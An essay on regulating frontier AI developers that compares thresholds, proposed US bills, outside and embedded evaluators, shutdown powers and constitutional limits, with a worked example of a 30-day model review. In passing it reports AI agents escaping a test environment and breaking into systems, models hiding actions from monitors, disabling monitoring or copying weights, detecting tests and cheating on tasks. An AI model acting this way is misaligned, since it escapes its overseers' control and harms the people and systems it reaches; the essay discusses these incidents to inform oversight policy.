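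A threshold based on training can also miss models that gain much of their ability by computing for longer while they answer. In September 2024, shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released an early version of o1 and a smaller model, o1-mini, both of which work this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan say o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

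Even counting the computation is difficult, because a developer may use one model to write training material for another, or restart a run that failed halfway, and the law has to specify whether that computation counts. If a large model designs a better and much smaller successor, the successor may escape regulation. Companies could also stay under the threshold by splitting up a training run or distilling a large model into a small one. No government has an independent technical way to check the totals companies report.

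Legislators could instead regulate any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities. Officials would also learn about dangers late, even though much of the purpose of regulation is to identify them.

### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as whole companies, in a paper they wrote shortly before Ball joined the White House's science office. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a law could instead count only spending on computing power.

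Frontier AI developers can be compared to banks, which governments supervise as companies because their products change constantly and poor management can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Developers also update their models often, and a model's safety depends partly on how well the company monitors it and secures its systems. By contrast, regulators can approve drugs product by product because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory.

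A company-wide mandate can cover risks that don't come from any single model. A developer might let a rival government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below any computing threshold. Or it might use its best model to trade on financial markets instead of selling it.

Regulating companies rather than individual models also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, so a law that requires a safety report for every new model must define how large a change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found, and report big decisions in between.

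One objection is that a developer could split its spending among several subsidiaries to avoid coverage. One reply is that courts and regulators treat companies under common control as one in banking and labour law, and that with so few frontier developers, such a split would be obvious. SB 53 already adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates.

The objection that small companies can build dangerous models is harder to answer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against generic thresholds based on a company's size, partly because DeepSeek was a small company when it produced a very influential model. It adds that such thresholds can catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A trigger based on AI spending solves the second problem but not the first. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to companies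 well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer. They argue that the leading developers would still need special attention, because their systems would pose dangers that other companies' systems didn't yet pose.

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that pass both its computing threshold and its $500 million revenue threshold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded the computing threshold in October 2025. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns.

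A company's revenue is a poor guide to the danger it poses. Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritise selling to the public, could build a model as capable as OpenAI's and still have too little revenue for most of the law to apply. A spending trigger would cover it once its research budget passed $1 billion.

The best trigger may combine spending and capability, an option that Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for. A law could cover every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research, including those that don't release their models. It could also cover any company that releases a model nearly as capable as the leading ones, which would bring in future companies like DeepSeek that fall below the spending threshold. Outsiders can test a released model, so a company would gain little by refusing to test it. The law would miss a small company that keeps a dangerous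 model in-house, and no one could recall a foreign company's open model after testing it. But it would cover most frontier development, and regulators would have only a handful of companies to supervise.

### What a misuse-only mandate leaves out

Trump's June 2026 order, as published in the Federal Register, is close to a misuse-only mandate because it selects models for review based only on their cyber capabilities. A model that often deceived its users but was no better at hacking than older models would fall outside the review.

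In practice the two dangers overlap, because a model that escapes from a test environment usually has to break into something. A good cyber test would have shown that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack could find new software flaws, but not that they would exploit one without permission. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after testing how the model behaved, and the order doesn't ask the government to run tests of that kind.

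A review of finished models would also have come too late for the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, even if it had covered loss of control. SB 53, by contrast, includes a model that evades its developer's control in its definition of catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue for a narrower mandate in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*. They want regulators to name the exact market failure they are trying to fix, and to restrict developers in advance only for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. Competition may solve some problems without regulation. For example, companies may make models easier to control because programmers prefer them that way. Helping someone make a biological weapon easily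 meets their test for restrictions. Loss of control is harder to specify, because nobody knows what form a disaster would take.

The incidents of 2026 have made some AI risks specific enough to define in law. A law could cover a model escaping a test environment, disabling monitoring systems or copying weights without authorisation, and need not cover everything that someone might call unsafe AI. Waiting to deal with other harms until after they occur also doesn't work for accidents that are irreversible or too large for developers to pay for.

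### Does a broad mandate invite delay and political use?

The more risks a regulator tests for, the more safe models it will delay. Suppose each test wrongly fails a safe model 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With one test, a regulator would hold up one safe model in 20. With three, for cyber misuse, biological misuse and loss of control, it would hold up one in seven. With ten, it would hold up two in five. Adding loss of control to the mandate is therefore worth some delay, but adding job losses, bias and misinformation to the same review would be a mistake. Agencies that already deal with employment or discrimination can handle those problems without stopping a release.

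A regulator that is too confident about which designs are safe can also hold back better ones. Bryan and Teodoridis describe how the Atomic Energy Commission decided by 1962 to accept applications only for "proven reactor concepts", even though there were dozens of possible reactor types. The world ended up with mostly light water reactors, which even then did not look like the safest or most efficient design. An AI regulator that approved only familiar training methods might block a new one that made models easier to control. Its mandate should therefore specify the results that developers must avoid and let them choose the methods.

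Political abuse depends more on how vague the criteria are than on how many risks a mandate covers. Trump's order covers only cyber capabilities, yet it left officials plenty of freedom to favour or punish companies. They keep the benchmark secret, and A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get a model early. SB 53 covers several kinds of risk but sets a minimum scale for each, such as serious injury or death for more than 50 people or over $1 billion of property damage from one incident. An official would find it hard to stretch that definition to cover a chatbot's political opinions. The Senate draft that Stan describes, which includes a power to block "unsafe" models, would need a similar definition.

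A precise list can miss new dangers, however. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act was more than 100 pages long and did not mention large language models. Someone has to update the list, and whoever does gains power over the industry. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

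This is slower, and a year is a long time in AI. But Trump has already told federal agencies not to buy "woke AI", and a federal regulator that answered to him and could extend its own mandate might add political bias to the list of dangers.

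## What powers should the regulator have, and what should limit them?

A regulator of frontier developers mainly needs to see what happens inside the companies. It also needs a narrow power to stop a model that is too dangerous to release or keep using. Officials could easily abuse that power, so the law should make them publish their criteria, meet deadlines, give reasons and answer to a court. Two bills introduced in July 2026 contain some of these limits, but neither has become law.

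### Five proposals from 2026

Anthropic had previously asked mainly for transparency laws. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules modelled on those for airliners. Under these rules, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests.

The same month, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a 269-page draft for public comment. Besides freezing state laws for three years, it would have required audits of the largest developers every six months. House Democrats publicly opposed it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

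On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. The same day Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House. In November Amodei added five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

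| Proposal | Whom it covers | What triggers action | Strongest power | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June plan | Models above a computing threshold | An outside test finds unacceptable risk | Block or reverse a release | Officials may act on only four named risks |
| Great American AI Act | The largest developers | A six-monthly schedule | Outside audits | The freeze on state laws ends after three years |
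| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for big spenders | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | Suspend development, release or internal use | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from selling access to models whose computing cost over $100 million | An incident that has already happened | Shut the model down | Appeal to officials and then to a federal court |
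| Amodei's November principles | Frontier developers | Each new frontier model | Make developers wait before using it for AI research | State laws and liability stay in force |

None of the bills got far in 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a month later one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee session in September and wanted to add rules on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. After the midterms, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) still described federal legislation as largely stalled. Bills that haven't passed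 when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will be running the committees, and Trump will still be able to veto any bill that passes.

The FRONTIER Act's supporters have different interests. When Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, he stressed American leadership in AI and she stressed threats to security and safety. The bill accordingly combines a national standard with outside checks. Fathom, a nonprofit that supports the bill, takes no money from AI companies, but it developed the bill's system of private evaluators and wants its idea to succeed. Anthropic already follows some of the practices it wants Congress to require, so a law would burden it less than its competitors.

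### Powers to find out what is happening

**Outside testing.** Developers test their own models but have little reason to look for harms to third parties. Anthropic's plan would require an outside test of each large model for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and for the ability to automate AI research. The testers would need a version of the model without safeguards, because anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. They would also need enough time to draw out abilities that a quick test would miss.

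Tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested. Each extra test also adds false alarms, which is a reason to keep to these four risks.

**Licensed private evaluators.** A government agency could run the tests, but it would struggle to match developers' salaries. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) that governments license and supervise private evaluators. Amodei would accept either arrangement. Under the FRONTIER Act, each "very large" developer would hire a licensed private evaluator. These are developers that over three years have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The evaluator would report at least every six months to the company and to a new under secretary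 in the Commerce Department.

This arrangement is weak because the company chooses and pays its own evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and those agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests a remedy. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

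The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of this remedy. Officials could order a repeat assessment to check an evaluator's work, and an evaluator could lose its licence if it approved a model that turned out to be inadequately protected. But the developer would still choose the evaluator. If only five companies needed one, an evaluator that lost a client could lose a fifth or more of its income. The bill would also shield licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove another reason to be strict.

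They would accept a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a surprisingly loose standard that few people would accept for airliners. A model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits would pass even with a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $50 billion.

**Embedded evaluators.** A report every six months can miss a model that a company trains and uses between reports. An evaluator inside the company can notice it much sooner, which would also make it harder for developers to race in secret. Evaluators need to see training logs, internal messages and records of computing use as well as the finished model.

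American bank regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks, with mixed results. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades run from London, although dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had kept information from the examiners and that they had failed to follow up on warning signs. Supervisors can also see a problem and do too little about it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had.

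Examiners may also come to share the outlook of the people they work beside. A law could rotate examiners between companies, bar them for a few years from taking jobs at companies they have examined, and have them report to the regulator as well as to the company. It should also set a deadline for the company to fix a serious problem and require the regulator to act if the company misses it.

**Incident reporting.** The FRONTIER Act would fix the main gap in California's law, because theft of model weights or loss of control would count as incidents even if nobody got hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That time runs from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so a company might avoid investigating to delay the deadline. An embedded evaluator with a duty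 to report would make that harder. The bill also doesn't define "loss of control", so it's unclear whether a brief escape counts.

The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days and excludes incidents during "structured testing". Its text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covered the attack, and officials could reply that it stopped applying once the agents left the test environment. The law should settle this in advance.

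### Powers to stop or slow a developer

A regulator may need the power to block a model because its developer may accept a risk that society would not. By the time a test finds a danger, the developer may have spent billions of dollars on the model and promised it to customers. To overrule the developer, officials need to know how dangerous the model is and how well its safeguards work. Even then, they may be too cautious, favour one company over another or act only after the weights have been published and can't be recalled.

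The Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict a model or shut it down, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the sponsors announced it days after OpenAI said one of its models had gone rogue. Officials could act only after an incident, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor or unintentionally killing at least ten people. This makes the power harder to abuse, but officials couldn't use it when a test finds a danger before any harm occurs. The bill also wouldn't cover companies that don't sell access to their models.

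Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could act earlier, and could restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release. An order could also cover new models trained largely on the blocked model's answers. Officials would have to show an "imminent" catastrophic risk, meaning that the risk exists now, but not necessarily that the disaster is close. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

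The fines may be too small to deter developers. A developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter takes in about $185 million a day, so a new model that raised sales by a tenth would bring in an extra $18.5 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for defying an order is $10 million a day for each violation, which could leave the developer better off disobeying. The Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million is slightly more than the added revenue. The FRONTIER Act also provides for court orders and prison sentences of up to ten years, which would probably worry executives more than the fines.

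**Limits on AI-driven self-improvement.** No developer wants to be the only one that stops using its newest model for AI research, so Amodei wants the 60-to-90-day wait to apply to all of them. To enforce it, a regulator would need to know which models researchers use, for what work and with how much computing power, which it could not learn by looking at products.

Companies could try to evade the limit by relabelling their work. Writing software to train models faster is capability research, but a developer might call it product engineering. Other work, such as building better monitoring tools, can serve both safety and capability. Embedded evaluators could judge the hard cases. A simpler rule would bar the new model from all AI research except an approved list of safety projects, but it would delay some useful safety work.

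**A tax on risk.** Officials don't know enough to tax a developer's expected harm accurately, but they could base a cruder tax on things inspectors can check. Suppose a developer spends $50 billion a year on AI and pays a tax of 1 per cent of that if its security and containment pass inspection, or 5 per cent if they don't. Passing would save it $2 billion a year, so it would pay up to that amount for better precautions.

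Taxing reported near-misses would be a mistake, because companies would stop reporting them. A tax also lets a company continue dangerous practices if it pays, so it would work best for encouraging ordinary safety improvements. Neither July bill includes a tax.

### Limits on the regulator

Published criteria would avoid the main faults of the secret White House framework, and officials could still keep the test questions secret. Before officials issue a final order, the FRONTIER Act requires them to apply any methods they have published, but it doesn't require them to publish methods first. A law should require officials to publish their methods before they issue a final order.

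Deadlines stop officials from blocking a product by never deciding, but they can also lead to hurried approvals. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that American drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration disputed the data, but it is easy to see why a deadline would encourage reviewers to rush. A regulator should therefore be able to get one short extension if it can explain why it needs one.

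Written reasons give a court something to review. Expiry dates force officials to justify an old decision with new evidence. The FRONTIER Act does well on both:

- A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days, and officials cannot repeat it on the same facts.
- The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and officials must decide the case within 30 days of the request.
- A final order needs written findings and lapses after 90 days unless officials make new ones.
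- Officials must publish final orders, with redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days.
- The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

The Kill Switch Act offers companies less protection. A company would have 48 hours to ask officials to reconsider an order, and the request would fail if they didn't answer within five days. The company could go to a federal appeals court, but the order would have no expiry date. Each year, homeland security officials would also redefine which companies and models the law covers. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the size thresholds but not lower them, so they could exempt companies but not add new ones.

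Another clause of the FRONTIER Act responds to improvised controls like the one the government used in June 2026. It would make the Act's emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army, but a company could then ask a court whether that was the real reason.

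Neither bill makes the regulator independent. The commerce secretary, who answers to the president, would appoint the under secretary and could ignore the under secretary's advice. Funding is another weakness. The FRONTIER Act would charge fees to cover the cost of registering large developers, but other work would presumably depend on annual budgets, which Congress could cut after a company complained.

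A fixed levy would be safer, because the regulator should not have to attract companies to fund itself. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the institutions it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress later abolished that office. If five developers each spent $50 billion a year on AI, a levy of 0.1 per cent of that spending would raise $250 million a year.

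Federal rules can also weaken other checks. The FRONTIER Act would indefinitely stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, but if the federal regulator were weak, states would have little room to go further. Amodei, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, says federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and obeying it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

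### Can the government stop a company from publishing a model?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

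Courts have not settled whether publishing model weights is speech. In *Bernstein* (1999), an appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech, because programmers use code to share ideas, and that requiring a license to export it was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because people can't read ideas in billions of numbers.

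In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that code is speech but decided that the ban was aimed at what the program did. This reasoning should help a regulator that blocks a model because it can help someone make a pathogen, but not one that objects to the model's political opinions.

The regulator's powers also need procedural limits. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for licensing films. It held that a censor must go to court promptly, carry the burden of proof and restrain a film only briefly in the meantime. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to sue, and generally could do so only after a final order, which could take 45 days. Before that order, courts could still hear claims that the power itself was unconstitutional. A safer law would require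 officials to ask a judge within two weeks to confirm any ban on publishing weights.

Rules for models that stay on a company's own servers should be easier to defend in court, because the company is running a service. Reporting requirements raise a smaller legal problem, though in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. A company can report stolen weights or escaped agents without taking a position on a political controversy, so a requirement to report them has a better chance in court.

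### Critics on both sides

Some critics don't want the government to have these powers at all. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warns that the Kill Switch Act would let officials shut down AI "on a whim". This ignores that the Act requires an incident first, though that requirement is weaker than it looks. A loss of control counts as an incident, and it includes any case outside testing in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. A coding agent that cheats on a task might qualify.

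The stronger version of this objection is that officials could pressure developers without formally using their power to block models. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June without a formal order, and officials with that legal power could ask for other favours in the same way. These critics can accept disclosure and lawsuits after harm, but they think licensing gives too much power to officials who know less than the developers. Requiring written reasons and allowing court review would reduce the danger only if companies were willing to sue a government that is also their customer.

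Other critics think licensing would allow far too much. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe and that humanity would get no second chance after a failure, so they want an international ban on developing it. Licensing could make matters worse by giving official approval to the race to build it. Each model might pass because it was too weak to do lasting damage, and its developer could then use it to build a stronger one. If every generation carried a 2 per cent risk of an irreversible disaster that tests couldn't detect, the risk over ten generations would be about 18 per cent, however fair the licensing procedure.

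That is a good argument against treating a passed test as proof of safety. But a ban would face the problems of foreign competition and verification discussed earlier. Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's programme but calls Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate". Amodei expects that governments may need harsher measures if AI becomes more like nuclear material than airliners.

### A thirty-day decision

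Suppose a law combined the best of these proposals. A developer with $80 billion in annual revenue submits a model, and a test finds that it can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The regulator has 30 days to decide.

The regulator should first check whether the result is right. Suppose that 5 per cent of submitted models have this ability, and that the test catches 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 dangerous ones and about 48 safe ones, so a flagged model is roughly as likely to be safe as dangerous. A second test that is equally accurate but uses a different method would settle most cases. If a flagged model failed that test too, the chance that it is dangerous would rise to about 94 per cent, and if it passed, the chance would fall to about 9 per cent.

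Suppose also that releasing a dangerous model without good safeguards would cause $1 billion of expected harm a month, and that the only cost of a month's delay is the $660 million in sales the developer would lose, as in the earlier example.

| What the regulator knows | Chance the model is dangerous | Expected harm from a month of release | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed the first test | 49% | $490 million | Release, by a small margin |
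| It failed both tests | 94% | $940 million | Hold |
| It failed the first and passed the second | 9% | $90 million | Release |

The regulator should wait for the second test because the result can change its decision. The estimate of harm matters just as much. If the estimate were $10 billion a month, even a model that passed the second test would be worth holding back. Officials who could choose the estimate after a company submitted its model could justify almost any decision, so the regulator should publish its assumptions before companies submit their models.

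The month might go as follows:

1. **Day 1:** The developer submits the model with and without its safeguards, and the regulator assigns an evaluator at random.
2. **Day 10:** The evaluator reports the dangerous result to the regulator and the developer.
3. **Day 13:** The developer replies and proposes stronger safeguards.
4. **Day 20:** A second evaluator finishes an independent test, which the model also fails.
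5. **Day 27:** Both evaluators finish trying to defeat the new safeguards.
6. **Day 30:** The regulator publishes its decision and reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

If the safeguards prevent 80 per cent of the harm, the remaining expected harm is about $190 million a month. That is less than the cost of delay, so the regulator should let the developer sell access through its own servers. It should not let the developer publish the weights, because users could then remove the safeguards. If the safeguards fail, the regulator should block the release for 90 days and say what the developer must fix.

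If the regulator misses the deadline, the developer should be free to release the model. A judge should be able to extend the deadline once, by up to 30 days. This pushes officials to decide, but it is safe only if the regulator has enough staff to finish the tests in time.

The other proposals would handle the case differently. Officials could not use the Kill Switch Act, because no incident had happened. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer wouldn't have to submit the model for approval. If the developer's evaluator concluded that the danger was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model, possibly after its release. Anthropic's June plan is closest to the procedure here, but it leaves the protections against favouritism to be worked out.

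A model that tries to escape would need a different response, because filters on customers' questions wouldn't help. The developer's staff may have been using the model for weeks before submitting it, so the regulator would have to restrict internal use on the first day. An embedded evaluator should have raised the alarm before then.
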